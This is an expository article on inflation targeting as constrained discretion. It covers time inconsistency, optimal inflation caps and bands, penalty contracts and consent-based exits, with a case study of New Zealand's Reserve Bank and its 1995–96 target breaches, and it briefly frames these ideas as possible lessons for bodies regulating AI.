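# Inflation targeting as constrained discretion, and what AI safety bodies could take from it

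## Rules, discretion and the idea of constrained discretion

Under inflation targeting, a government or its central bank announces a numerical goal for inflation, the yearly rate at which the general level of prices rises, and the central bank decides how to reach it. New Zealand adopted the approach first, in 1990, and Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Australia followed within a few years. The economists Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin described it as constrained discretion, because the bank may choose whatever policy circumstances require, subject to a public commitment to a stated goal.

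Constrained discretion has a use outside economics because elected politicians often have to hand decisions to specialists who know more than they do. Legislators who set up bodies to evaluate or regulate advanced artificial intelligence are in that position, but there is no agreed number to target and some mistakes would be permanent. Whether the central bankers' solution would work for them depends on the problem it was meant to solve, which begins with the limits of what a central bank controls.

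### What a central bank controls

A central bank influences prices indirectly, mainly through one short-term interest rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight. When the central bank raises its rate, borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms spend less, and firms facing weaker demand hire fewer people and raise wages and prices more slowly. Each step takes time, because companies finish investments they have already begun and wage agreements often run for a year or more. In *Making Discretion in Monetary Policy More Rule-Like*, Mishkin (2017) estimated that several years may pass before outsiders can tell from the inflation figures whether a central bank took the right steps. The bank therefore has to act on a forecast, because waiting until inflation rises would be too late.

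People also react to what they think the central bank will do next. Bernanke (2003) recalled that economists in the 1960s had hoped to steer the economy with mathematics that engineers had developed for guiding missiles. He was speaking as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, in *A Perspective on Inflation Targeting*. Unlike the parts of a missile, workers, firms and investors try to anticipate the forces acting on them, so the same quarter-point cut in interest rates can have quite different effects depending on what they infer from it.

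### Friedman's rule and the record of discretion

For decades economists argued about how much freedom a central bank should have. Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of rules, wanted it to have almost none. Under the "k-percent rule" he proposed in 1960, the central bank would make the money supply grow by the same percentage every year, whatever the state of the economy. According to Bernanke (2003), in *"Constrained Discretion" and Monetary Policy*, Friedman hoped to prevent mistakes like the Federal Reserve's in the 1930s, when it let the money supply collapse and made the Great Depression much worse. He also wanted policy to be predictable and harder for politicians to influence. He favored a rule partly because he did not believe that anybody understood the timing and size of monetary policy's effects well enough to base policy on them.

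But such a rule works only while money and prices keep the relationship they had when the rule was written. In the late 1980s, Switzerland's central bank had a growth target for the monetary base (cash plus the deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank). In 1988 a new payment system and new liquidity requirements let Swiss banks get by with far smaller deposits. The same monetary base could then support much more spending, and by sticking to its target the central bank let inflation climb above 5%. No country has ever adopted the k-percent rule itself, so the evidence comes from looser money targets like the Swiss one. Still, the Swiss case counts heavily against fixed money growth, because the bank did what its target required and got the inflation the target was meant to prevent.

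Bernanke also reports a further objection from opponents of rules. Announcing an unbreakable rule may persuade hardly anyone, because the public knows that a central bank can drop its rule when following it would be harmful.

Under pure discretion, policymakers set interest rates as events unfold and promise nothing about their aims. American policy came close to this in the 1960s and 1970s, when many economists believed that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. This seemed to work for a few years. Unemployment stayed below 4% through the second half of the 1960s while inflation rose only moderately, because after two decades of stable prices people expected them to continue. People then came to expect higher inflation. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, went from 2.6% in February 1973 to 9.8% in February 1975, and unemployment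 reached 9% that May. The Federal Reserve would tighten policy when inflation became alarming and loosen it when the slowdown began to hurt, so both problems persisted, and core inflation was back at 9.8% in September 1980. The cycle ended only when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker kept money tight through the recession of 1981–82, in which unemployment peaked at 10.8%.

Bernanke blames monetary policy for most of this. The usual rival explanation is the price of oil, but he points out that oil tripled from about $11 to more than $34 a barrel in the two years after the end of 1998, while core inflation stayed between 1.5 and 2%. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since, as he concedes, the economy had also become more energy-efficient by then. Several of the mistakes he lists were also errors of analysis, in which officials overestimated how fast the economy could grow and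 blamed union wage demands for inflation. If such errors had been the only problem, the solution would have been better research, and there would have been less reason to limit officials' discretion.

### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that choosing the best policy at each moment gives worse results than holding to a plan, even when policymakers agree on society's goals and know exactly what their actions will do. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to promise in advance stops being the best one to carry out once people have relied on it. The finding overturned the main argument for discretion. As *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* describes the debate, discretion appeared to dominate until 1977 because a free central bank could always choose any desirable policy, and so could never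 do worse than a rule.

Kydland and Prescott's simplest illustration is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, and the government says it will not build dams. But once the houses are there, it makes sense to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for dams it never wanted.

For inflation, they used a relationship between unemployment and surprise. In current notation it reads

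u = λ(πᵉ − π) + u*

where u is unemployment, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they settled wages, u* is the unemployment rate that prevails when nobody is surprised, and λ is a positive constant. Suppose that λ is one half and u* is 5%. Workers expect inflation of 2% and sign wage agreements on that footing. If the central bank lets inflation run to 4%, firms find labour cheap compared with what they can charge, they hire more people, and unemployment falls to 4%. But workers notice. Next year they expect 4% and ask for wages to match, so inflation of 4% now buys nothing and unemployment returns to 5%. To repeat the trick the bank would have to produce 6%. The climb ends at a rate so unpleasant that the bank no longer wants to spring another surprise. At that point people expect exactly the inflation they get, and unemployment stands at 5%, just as it would have if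 the bank had stayed at 2%.

In Kydland and Prescott's own version, workers understand the bank's incentives and expect high inflation from the start, so the bank does not get even the first year's gain.

The result holds even when policymakers are far-sighted and act in good faith, because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect, through expectations, the decisions people make today. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traced the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research when it explained the two men's Nobel prize in economics in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004).

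Mishkin, who sat on the Federal Reserve's board during the early part of the 2007–09 financial crisis, does not think this story describes real central bankers. He argues that officials who know surprise inflation brings no lasting gain can choose not to create it, and that, if anything, they tend to worry too little about inflation that is too low. He thinks the temptation comes from politicians, who want lower unemployment soon and press the bank to provide it. Bernanke (2010), in *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, likewise pointed to gains that are popular before an election and disappear after it. The source of the temptation affects how an institution should be designed. A bank that gives in to its own temptation needs a limit on what it may do, while a bank under political pressure needs protection from the people who appoint it. A public target can help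 in both cases, because it limits the bank and gives officials a reason to refuse political demands.

### A framework instead of a rule

Bernanke and Mishkin (1997), in *Inflation Targeting*, argued that the countries then adopting inflation targets had found a position between rules and discretion. They described an inflation target as a broad framework that allows the central bank constrained discretion, not an ironclad rule like Friedman's. Unlike Friedman's rule, which fixes what the bank does every year, a target sets the result the bank must achieve and leaves the steps to its judgement.

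*Inflation Targeting* (Bernanke et al., 1999) uses case studies of nine countries to support the view of inflation targeting as constrained discretion. In practice, the target constrained policy in the long run but left central banks considerable room in the short run. If a jump in oil prices pushed inflation up, for example, a bank did not have to cause a sharp downturn to return to its target by the next quarter. It could target a price index that excluded the most volatile items, or give itself longer to return to target.

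In a February 2003 speech, Bernanke summarized constrained discretion in two principles. First, the central bank must establish, through its words and especially its actions, a strong commitment to keeping inflation low and stable, which includes avoiding deflation, a sustained fall in prices. Second, as long as inflation stays low and stable, the bank should try to limit swings in output and employment over the business cycle, as far as its imperfect knowledge allows.

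Bernanke argues that a commitment to low and stable inflation makes it easier for a central bank to limit swings in output and employment. In 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by 4.75 percentage points in just under a year to fight a recession, and expectations of inflation hardly moved. He compared a central bank's commitment to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, because giving up some freedom in advance can leave you better off.

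The evidence for that is mixed, though. Debelle and Fischer estimated in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) that in the early 1980s Germany gave up output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point of lower inflation, against about 1.8% in the United States, even though the Bundesbank had about the strongest reputation for low inflation of any central bank. Bernanke himself wrote in 1999 that there was no evidence that inflation targeting had significantly reduced such losses in any country. Credibility seems to help a bank that already has low inflation respond to a recession, but it has not obviously reduced the output lost in bringing inflation down in the first place.

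The constraint is also weaker than the word suggests. As Bernanke noted in March 2003, central banks are usually the main enforcers of their own targets, even where someone else chose the number. For this reason, advocates of strict rules complain that inflation targeting leaves the bank too much discretion.

### Who sets the goal, and who chooses the means

Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. Goal independence is the freedom to choose the final objective, so a bank that has it could decide that steady output matters more than steady prices. Instrument independence is the freedom to choose the means. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its goals were set in a contract with the government. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind. Debelle and Fischer pointed out that a strict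 monetary rule does not require an independent central bank, since a technical institute could carry it out.

An official of the Boston Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, has described the same distinction as one between the "what" and the "how" of policy, with elected representatives deciding the what. Bernanke argued in 2010 that democratic legitimacy requires the government to set the goals, while the long delay before policy takes effect calls for decision-makers who can look beyond the next election. The line between the two is not always sharp. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices, maximum employment and moderate long-term interest rates, but has not set a number for any of them. When Bernanke proposed in 2003 that the Federal Reserve should say what figure counts as price stability, he was in effect asking it to complete its own goal.

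This resembles a familiar problem in the economics of delegation. A principal (here the government or legislature) hands a decision to an agent (the central bank) that has information about current conditions that the principal cannot verify. Dictating every decision would waste that information, but an agent with no limits may misuse its freedom. The principal therefore lets the agent choose freely among some options and rules out the rest, for instance with a cap on inflation. A formal model shows that such a cap is the best mandate available under certain conditions. Limits are usually needed because the agent and principal want different things, but in Kydland and Prescott's example a limit helps even though they want the same thing, because it changes what everyone else expects.

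The theory needs a caution because central banks do not choose inflation directly. They set an interest rate, which affects inflation after a delay, and inflation also depends on oil prices, exchange rates and much else. An inflation target therefore constrains an outcome that the bank only partly controls, and leaves it free to set the interest rate. Luck can make a careful bank miss its target or a careless one hit it.

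Moving the limit to something more controllable would make compliance easier to check, but Swiss inflation reached 5% under such a target. Bernanke replied in 1999 to critics who preferred these targets that if money growth has a stable relationship with future inflation, the bank can use it as one input to its inflation forecast, and if it does not, there is no reason to target it. Mishkin would keep the limit on the outcome and have the bank explain in advance how it would change interest rates as conditions changed. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, does this by publishing the path it expects its interest rate to follow, along with scenarios showing how that path would shift if the economy turned out differently. Outsiders can then check each decision against the announced pattern without waiting years for its effect on inflation.

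## Why a limited range of permitted choices can be the best mandate

The case for leaving a central bank any freedom depends on the bank knowing things about current conditions that the government cannot verify. Without this private information, the government could set a rule specifying the best policy for each situation and check that the bank follows it. But a bank with private information can also abuse it by claiming year after year that conditions justify a little extra stimulus.

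Matthew Canzoneri asked in 1985 how much freedom a bank in that position should have, and he expected the best answer to be complicated. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found a simple one. The legislature should set an inflation cap and let the bank choose any rate up to it. The cap should be lower when the temptation is greater relative to the importance of the private information, and if the temptation is severe enough, the bank should have no discretion.

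A cap is a special case of interval delegation, in which an agent may choose freely between a lower and an upper limit. Bengt Holmström studied this kind of delegation in the 1970s and 1980s, and economists have since applied it to tariffs, government budgets and inflation. Whether an interval is the best mandate depends on what the agent knows, what tempts it, and what happens when it crosses a limit.

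### What the bank knows and what tempts it

Each period of the model has three steps. Workers first settle their wages based on the inflation they expect, x. The bank then privately observes s, the inflation rate that would be best for society that period if unemployment were not a concern. Finally, the bank chooses actual inflation, p. Unemployment is then U + x − p, where U is unemployment when inflation matches workers' expectations, measured from the level society would like. Unemployment therefore falls below U when inflation is higher than workers expected.

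In the paper's interpretation, only the bank knows the best inflation rate because people differ in their preferences or information about inflation. The bank sees the overall picture, while each person sees only a small part of it.

Society's loss in each period is

½ [(U + x − p)² + (p − s)²]

so society dislikes both unemployment above the desired level and inflation away from s. The bank minimizes exactly the same loss. It has no private agenda, and the only problem is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described: once workers have fixed their wages, the bank takes x as given and gains by surprising them.

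At that point its best choice is p = (U + x + s)/2. Workers understand this, so they expect inflation to average U plus the average value of s. Inflation is therefore higher than it should be by U, and unemployment is no lower.

The bank would raise inflation by half a point for each one-point rise in s, whether it committed in advance or chose freely. So a bank that chooses freely responds to its information by the right amount, but its inflation is too high on average. A good mandate would lower the average while interfering as little as possible with the response, and a cap does roughly that.

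### A worked example

The figures in this illustrative example were computed for this reference, using the quadratic loss above from the working-paper version of the model by Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2002). The temptation U is 0.75, and s is equally likely to take any value from 0% to 4%, so it averages 2%.

A bank with complete freedom chooses 1.75 + s/2, which ranges from 1.75% to 3.75% and averages 2.75%. The expected loss is 0.896. If the legislature instead fixes inflation at 2%, the average is right but the bank's information goes unused, and the expected loss is 0.948. In this case, complete freedom gives a slightly better result than a fixed target.

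The ideal is full commitment with s public, so that everybody can check whether the bank is keeping to its plan. Inflation is then 1 + s/2, and the loss is 0.615. This outcome isn't achievable when only the bank sees s. Suppose the legislature told the bank to report s and then set inflation at 1 + s/2. Workers would expect 2%, and the bank would do best by always overstating s by 0.75.

If the legislature caps inflation at 2.5%, expected inflation falls to 2.25%, and the bank would like to choose 1.5 + s/2. That reaches 2.5% when s is 2%, so the cap binds half the time. It lowers the expected loss to 0.750, which closes a little over half of the gap between free choice and full commitment.

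The cap also affects the bank's behavior when it does not bind. With s at 1%, a bank without a cap would choose 2.25% inflation, while a bank with a 2.5% cap chooses 2%. Workers know that inflation cannot exceed the cap, so they settle for lower wage increases, and the bank then needs less inflation to keep unemployment at the level it wants.

To find the best cap, let c be the value of s at which the cap starts to bind. Below c the bank chooses freely, and above c it chooses the cap, which is what it would have chosen at c. Averaging over all values of s gives expected inflation of x = U + c − c²/8.

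Raising c slightly increases expected inflation by (4 − c)/4 per unit of c. Each extra point of expected inflation raises the expected loss by U, because unemployment averages U. The higher expected inflation therefore adds U(4 − c)/4 to the expected loss per unit of c.

The benefit is that the bank has more room when s is high. The cap rises by (8 − c)/8 for each unit of c. An extra point of permitted inflation is worth s − c when s is above c, which averages (4 − c)²/8 over all values of s. The benefit is therefore (4 − c)²/8 multiplied by (8 − c)/8.

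Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

U = (4 − c)(8 − c)/16

which has the solution c = 6 − 2√(1 + 4U), and the cap works out at 2 + c/4. With U at 0.75, c is 2 and the cap is 2.5%.

As U rises, c falls, and it reaches zero when U is 2. The cap is then 2% and binds whatever the bank observes, so the bank has no discretion left. The case s = 0, where the bank has the least reason to want inflation, shows why. If workers expect 2%, the bank in this case wants (U + 2)/2, which is below 2% only if U is less than 2. If the temptation U is greater than 2, the bank would push inflation above 2% even when s = 0, so its choices no longer reveal anything useful about s.

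| Temptation U | Best cap | Cap binds | Loss, free choice | Loss, fixed at 2% | Loss, best cap | Loss, full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.79% | 21% of the time | 0.396 | 0.698 | 0.388 | 0.365 |
| 0.75 | 2.50% | 50% | 0.896 | 0.948 | 0.750 | 0.615 |
| 1.25 | 2.28% | 72% | 1.896 | 1.448 | 1.366 | 1.115 |
| 2.00 | 2.00% | 100% | 4.333 | 2.667 | 2.667 | 2.333 |

The cap helps most when the temptation is moderate. When U is 0.25, a bank with no constraints does almost as well as one with a cap. A fixed rate of 2% does almost as well as the cap when U is 1.25. Whether a temptation counts as severe also depends on how much the bank's information matters. If s ranged only from 1% to 3%, the best mandate would leave no discretion once U reached 1, instead of 2.

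### Why a more elaborate mandate does no better

A legislature could use a more sophisticated rule than a cap, such as letting the bank exceed 2.5% this year if it accepts a lower limit next year, or requiring inflation to average a certain figure over two years, which is one of the rules Canzoneri discussed. Such rules make the bank keep inflation lower next year if it is high this year, in the hope that only a bank with a good reason will choose high inflation.

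The bank cares about the same things as society, so the only threat that deters it is a future that is worse for everybody. By contrast, an employer who docks a worker's pay keeps the money. In the 2004 version of their paper, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe identify this as a main reason why their result differs from most of the literature on contracts, where the best arrangement usually depends on past behavior.

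Their proof starts with any elaborate scheme and simplifies it step by step. Suppose a scheme threatens a worse future over some range of values of s, and inflation rises with s over that range. Moving inflation throughout the range a little closer to its average there leaves expected inflation unchanged, and society gains as long as the values of s follow a suitable distribution. Repeating the argument removes every threat about the future. Under the resulting policy, inflation is either constant or equal to what the bank would choose for itself, with no sudden jumps.

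The only constant part of the policy worth keeping is the one at the top, the cap. A constant part at the bottom would be a floor under inflation, which would force the bank to choose more inflation than it wants when s is low. Removing the floor makes the bank better off and lowers expected inflation, which helps society in every other state. In the example, a range with a lower end of 1.5% would do just as well as a cap, because the bank never wants a lower rate and so that end would never bind.

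The distribution of s has to satisfy a monotone hazard condition. Roughly, this concerns the ratio between the probability that s is higher than some value and how common values close to that one are. The ratio must fall as s rises, and a mirror-image condition must hold from the other end. The uniform distribution in the example satisfies both. If conditions are usually mild and occasionally extreme, the distribution may not, because the values in between are so rare that the ratio jumps. The 2004 version contains two examples in which the condition fails at a single point and the best mandate does depend on past behavior. Athey and colleagues use "discretion" to mean the freedom a bank has in ordinary times. They accept emergency clauses, and say everyone agrees on the need to opt out in rare and exotic events.

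Some of the other assumptions are harder to accept:

- **Conditions are independent from one period to the next.** In reality, whatever makes higher inflation desirable this year will often still be there next year.
- **The public does not find out afterwards what the bank knew.** Christopher Sleet, in a related model from 2001, found that the best mandate does depend on the past if the public later receives a sufficiently precise signal. Outsiders do learn a good deal about past conditions once the data arrive.
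- **The bank controls inflation exactly.** Central banks influence it only with a delay and a large margin of error, so a real bank could break a cap through bad luck.

It is also debatable how much private information central banks have. Athey and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks central banks in advanced countries have little private information should not want them to have much discretion. For a bank with none, they suggest a simple rule and would require the bank to explain any departure larger than a set amount. But they cite research by Christina and David Romer as possible evidence that the Federal Reserve has private information.

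I think the challenge is weaker than it looks, because even public information can justify discretion. Narayana Kocherlakota has pointed to "non-ruleable" information, which is hard to write into a rule in advance. If everyone can see a banking panic but nobody could have specified beforehand how to respond to it, a rule cannot use that information.

 

### When today's inflation depends on tomorrow's

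In the model so far, unemployment depends on the inflation that people expected for the current period. Most models that central banks now use look ahead instead. Many firms change their prices only occasionally, so when they do, they consider where prices are heading. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2017), in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, rework the problem on this basis. Their equation is

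p = κy + βq

where y is output relative to its normal level, q is the inflation people expect next period, and κ and β are positive constants.

Promises can now help the bank. Suppose it observes that fairly high inflation would be good this quarter. It could produce that inflation by overheating the economy, but if it also promises some inflation next quarter, firms raise prices today and less overheating is necessary. By next quarter the promise has already raised prices, and the bank would rather ignore it. This is time inconsistency again, but the direction of the temptation now depends on the promise. The bank is tempted to deliver less inflation than it promised if the promise was high, and more if it was low.

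The best mandate is still an interval, but its limits change over time. Each period the bank promises an inflation rate for the next one, and a schedule that society has fixed in advance uses that promise to set limits on inflation. The bank faces no limits if it promises the rate that a free bank would deliver on average. A lower promise brings a cap, and a higher promise brings a floor. The limit tightens as the promise moves further from that benchmark, and an extreme promise leaves the bank no discretion. With a quadratic loss and symmetric shocks, a bank that starts from the best initial promise never loses all its discretion, and a bank that starts elsewhere eventually regains some.

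Waki and colleagues also find that a fixed band is worse than no band in their model. In their symmetric case, inflation averages zero however wide the band is, so narrowing it doesn't improve expectations but does stop the bank from responding when a response is most useful.

This does not contradict the case for a fixed cap, because the bank in their main model has no wish to push inflation up on average. A fixed cap helps counter a steady pull in one direction, while a moving limit helps a bank keep promises that vary. Mishkin's argument that central bankers know better than to chase lower unemployment supports the moving limit, but his argument that politicians press them to do it supports the fixed cap.

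The moving interval is also more demanding in practice. Society has to commit permanently to a schedule of limits, although the bank cannot commit to anything, and the public has to follow a band that may change every quarter. The model leaves out the lower bound on interest rates, which can prevent a bank from delivering the inflation it promised. The paper also conjectures that the bank should have much more discretion if conditions are very persistent. Norges Bank's published interest-rate path is a milder version of the scheme, since the bank announces its intentions but the announcement sets no limit on its choices.

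### Limits that the bank can cross at a price

The caps and intervals above are limits the bank cannot cross. A real central bank sometimes misses its target however hard it tries, so a limit on inflation needs a consequence for crossing it. How useful that consequence is depends on who bears it.

Carl Walsh proposed in 1995 that the government should give its central bank a contract that penalizes it for inflation. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.75 units of loss for each percentage point of inflation would be enough. The bank would then choose 1 + s/2, and the loss from inflation and unemployment would be 0.615, as under full commitment. The government would not need to know s, because the penalty removes the temptation to inflate without changing how the bank responds to its information.

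This works only if the penalty falls on the bank and does society almost no harm. If the penalty were pure waste that everybody shared, the total loss would be higher than if the bank were left free. Even if the penalty applied only to inflation above 1%, the lowest rate the bank would choose, it would average 0.75 and bring the total loss to 1.365.

Economists call this kind of waste "money burning". Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell have worked out when the best mandate lets an agent have an exception in return for such waste, and when a plain cap is better. The result of Athey and colleagues is a case where a plain cap is better. Under their conditions, a threat that hurts everyone is never worth using, so exceptions that require this waste are not worth allowing either.

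Walsh's contract is hard to use for other reasons. Mishkin and Westelius (2006), in *Inflation Band Targeting and Optimal Inflation Contracts*, point out that central bankers are not paid much, that governments almost never pay officials by results, and that nobody knows how a particular governor weighs money against everything else. The contract would also reward the bank when inflation is too low, which would be hard to defend in public when unemployment is high.

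Christopher Clayton and Andreas Schaab have studied a more flexible variant of these contracts, in which the bank may change its own target, but only one period ahead, and is penalized for missing the target it chose. Since people learn the new target before they form their expectations, the bank cannot use the change to surprise them.

Mishkin and Westelius propose something simpler, a target band with a fixed penalty for the bank if inflation falls outside it. The penalty could be dismissal or, as in Britain, the embarrassment of a public letter. In their model, the central bank shares society's goals but also gives some weight to the wishes of a government seeking re-election. The government wants unemployment below its normal rate and cares too much about keeping unemployment steady. Its influence raises average inflation and makes the bank overreact to shocks.

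In the main example, the government puts five times as much weight on unemployment as on inflation, its influence over the bank is one half, and it wants unemployment half a point below normal. An extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by 0.64 points. Multiplying these together (5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64) gives average inflation 0.8 points above the ideal of 2%.

The band works because the bank controls inflation imperfectly. Each time it aims a little higher, it becomes a little more likely to land outside the band, so the expected penalty rises gradually, starting well before its aim reaches the edge. The following figures, computed for this reference from the paper's formulas and main parameter values, compare the pressure on the bank not to aim slightly higher under the ideal contract and under the best band, which is 1.2 percentage points either side of 2% with a penalty of 5 for a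 miss.

| Inflation the bank aims for | Pressure from the ideal contract | Pressure from the band |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.6% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.2% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 4.4% | 5.6 | 0.4 |

Inside the band the two are very close, except near the middle, where the band exerts no pressure and some excess inflation remains. Far outside the band, its pressure almost disappears, because a bank that is going to miss anyway has little to lose from a larger miss. This is a serious weakness, since political pressure is likely to be strongest during a large shock.

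In the simulation with the worst political pressure, the best band removed about 98% of the loss that this pressure caused. The best bands extended 0.9 to 1.4 points either side of the target, and inflation would leave them roughly 5 to 17% of the time, so occasional misses are normal with a well-designed band. A bank that never missed would probably have a band too wide to make a difference. Where shocks are larger, the band should be wider and the penalty for missing it higher, and the band brings less benefit.

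I would not rely on the 98% figure. It assumes that the government picks the best width and the best penalty for its own economy, and the paper acknowledges that its value for the strength of political influence has no empirical basis. The paper also compares its results with fourteen countries, where the distance from the middle of the band to its edge averaged 1.7 times the standard deviation of inflation, which is within the range it recommends. But individual countries ranged from 0.4 to 3.9, so the average is weak evidence that governments choose bands in this way.

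The band can also fail completely. When it is very narrow, the penalty is small, and the pressure for inflation is strong, the public expects the bank to miss, and the bank accepts the penalty rather than prove them wrong. A harsher penalty would solve this in theory, but governments may not be willing to impose it. Mishkin and Westelius give the example of the European Union's budget rules. Countries were supposed to pay fines for deficits above 3% of GDP, but governments were reluctant to fine them. They conclude that a band works best when the bank already has considerable protection from political pressure. In their model, a bank free of all government influence would choose the right policy without a band.

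### Crossing a limit with another party's consent

An agent could also leave its permitted range by getting someone else to agree. *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) studies this with two political factions that want different policies. One holds power at a time, and both may be biased in the same direction relative to society. Their disagreement creates a new problem, because policy changes with whoever is in office even if nothing else has changed.

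If the faction in power acts alone, the best mandate lets it choose any policy between a floor and a cap. As disagreement or bias grows, this range narrows until only one policy is permitted.

If the faction in power may also choose a policy outside the permitted set with the other faction's consent, an interval is usually a mistake. As long as society's preferred policy lies between those of the two factions, the best set consists of separate points with gaps between them. With an interval, the faction in power can often choose exactly the policy it wants, so it has no need to negotiate. If that policy falls in a gap, the faction has to choose between a permitted policy it likes less and a compromise that the other side will accept, and the compromise is closer to what society wants. In a mild downturn the two sides may fail to agree and policy stays where it is, but after a severe shock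 both prefer a change. The paper compares this with transfer programs in the United States, which change little in ordinary recessions but which both parties agreed to expand after the 2008 recession and during the Covid pandemic.

Whether to allow exit by consent depends on the size of the shared bias. Suppose the factions are equally large, their preferred policies are 2 points apart, and the standard deviation of the shocks is 1 point. The bounds in the paper's proof then imply that consent does at least as well as acting alone if the bias is below 1 point. If the bias is above 2 points, a single fixed policy with no exit is better than anything bargaining can produce. Between 1 and 2 points, the bounds are inconclusive. Consent fails when the bias is large because both factions want to move policy in the same wrong direction, so they agree too easily.

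For central banks, consent to exceed the limit is useful only if it comes from someone who does not share the temptation to inflate. In Mishkin and Westelius's model, the pressure for inflation comes from the government, so letting the bank exceed its limit whenever the finance minister agrees would remove the limit just when it is needed.

Dovis and colleagues also ask whether a mandate with no exit would survive, since the factions could later agree to abandon it. If both factions want something different from what society wants, they have every reason to do so. If the bias comes from time inconsistency, each faction would itself want to be bound before people form their expectations, so a narrow mandate can last. Dovis and colleagues see this as consistent with giving monetary policy to central banks with inflation targets. The finding that an interval is best for a faction acting alone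 relies on restrictions on how shocks are distributed, while the advantage of consent under a small bias holds for any distribution. The case for a narrow mandate also assumes that courts or some other outside body will enforce it.

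## New Zealand: a target band backed by the threat of dismissal

From 1990, New Zealand's finance minister could dismiss the governor of the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, if he performed inadequately in keeping inflation within an agreed range. Inflation went above that range in 1995 and again in 1996, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job both times.

New Zealand had reason to try something drastic. Inflation had run at around 10 to 15% a year since the early 1970s, according to McDermott and Williams of the Reserve Bank. A government elected in 1984 set out to reform the whole public sector and give each state agency a clear objective and clear lines of responsibility. According to a speech in BIS (2000), a collection of central bankers' speeches, the design that followed owed more to business schools than to monetary theory.

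### What the law required

The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* made stable prices the primary function of monetary policy. Before appointing or reappointing a governor, the finance minister had to agree targets with that person in a Policy Targets Agreement, publish it and lay it before Parliament. The governor then had a personal duty to keep the bank's actions consistent with the agreement. Croaking Cassandra's *Time for parliament to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (2015), a paper from a blog on New Zealand economic policy, points out that the Act gave the governor personally all the bank's powers.

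At least every six months, the bank had to publish a statement explaining how it meant to reach the target, why it had chosen those means, and how its policy had worked over the previous period. The bank's board, which took no part in setting interest rates, judged the governor's performance and could recommend dismissal to the minister.

The government could also override the price stability objective. On the minister's advice, it could order the bank to pursue some other economic objective for up to 12 months, and could extend the order. It had to publish the order and lay it before Parliament, and the minister and governor then had 30 days to agree new targets. Ministers could not easily get around this procedure by telling the bank to buy or sell foreign currency, because the governor could refuse any such instruction that conflicted with price stability itself unless the government used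 the override.

In *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand*, Brash (1996) explained why he thought ministers were unlikely to misuse the override. A minister who believed that high interest rates were losing him votes would have to announce that the bank was setting price stability aside. Investors would probably respond by pushing interest rates up and the currency down, which would be unlikely to help him win an election.

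Ministers could still apply pressure in private. The Spinoff's *How Ruth Richardson tested Reserve Bank independence with ‘red alert’* describes a warning that Richardson, as finance minister, gave Brash. Arthur Grimes, who took part in the bank's decisions at the time, told the site he had not known of the warning and doubted Brash would have acted on it.

### Which shocks excused a miss

The minister and Brash signed the first agreement on 2 March 1990, and it was published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990). It required the bank to run policy "with the intention" of bringing annual inflation to between 0 and 2% by the year ending December 1992, and keeping it there until Brash's term ended in August 1993. A new government elected in October 1990 thought that lowering inflation this quickly would do too much harm to output and jobs, so it extended the deadline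 by a year.

Certain events would reopen the target:

- a change in the national sales tax, or a change in other indirect taxes that moved the price level by at least half a percentage point
- a significant change in export or import prices
- a crisis such as a natural disaster or a disease that killed much of the country's livestock
- a gap of at least half a point between the consumer price index and a measure that treated housing costs in the way other countries did

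The new target would allow only for the direct effect of the event. If oil became more expensive, the bank could accept the rise in petrol prices, but it had to prevent further increases as workers and firms tried to recover their losses. Wage and profit increases that began within New Zealand did not justify a new target.

In practice the bank handled such shocks by calculating "underlying" inflation, which left out their direct effects. It excluded oil prices in 1990–91 and 1994 and timber prices in 1993–94. It also excluded mortgage interest, because New Zealand's consumer price index counted it, so raising interest rates to fight inflation at first increased measured inflation.

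*New Zealand* (1997), a study in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Economic Policy Review*, criticized this arrangement because New Zealand's central bank was defining the measure of its own success. The national statistics agency produced the series without interest costs, but the bank decided which other shocks were large enough to leave out. In the second quarter of 1995, inflation was 4.6% on the full index and 2.2% on the bank's underlying measure, so Brash had missed his limit by either 2.6 points or 0.2, depending on the measure used.

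### The breaches of 1995 and 1996

The first breach followed a boom that the bank had underestimated. In December 1993 it considered higher interest rates premature and expected underlying inflation of 0.8% at the end of 1994 and 1.8% a year later. By mid-1994 the economy was growing at 6% a year. The interest rate on 90-day bank bills, the usual gauge of monetary policy in New Zealand, rose from below 5% in December 1993 to 9.5% a year later. Interest rates take time to affect inflation, so much of the tightening came too late to affect it in 1995.

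Reporters asked the finance minister, William Birch, whether he would dismiss Brash if inflation passed 2%. Birch answered that the bank's forecasts gave no reason to expect that, although several private forecasters already expected it. The bank changed its forecast in May 1995, and underlying inflation reached 2.2%. Brash took full responsibility for not acting sooner, but said that the breach was temporary and that he would not resign. Birch backed him. Underlying inflation fell to 2% in the year to September, but it was over the limit again by the first quarter of 1996, and figures released that October put it at 2.3%.

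The board's non-executive directors formally reviewed Brash's performance both times. They asked why inflation was heading out of the range, whether the bank had good reasons for not tightening earlier, how sound its forecasting methods were, and whether inflation would return to the range promptly. They found in his favor both times. Their reports to Birch and his replies were public.

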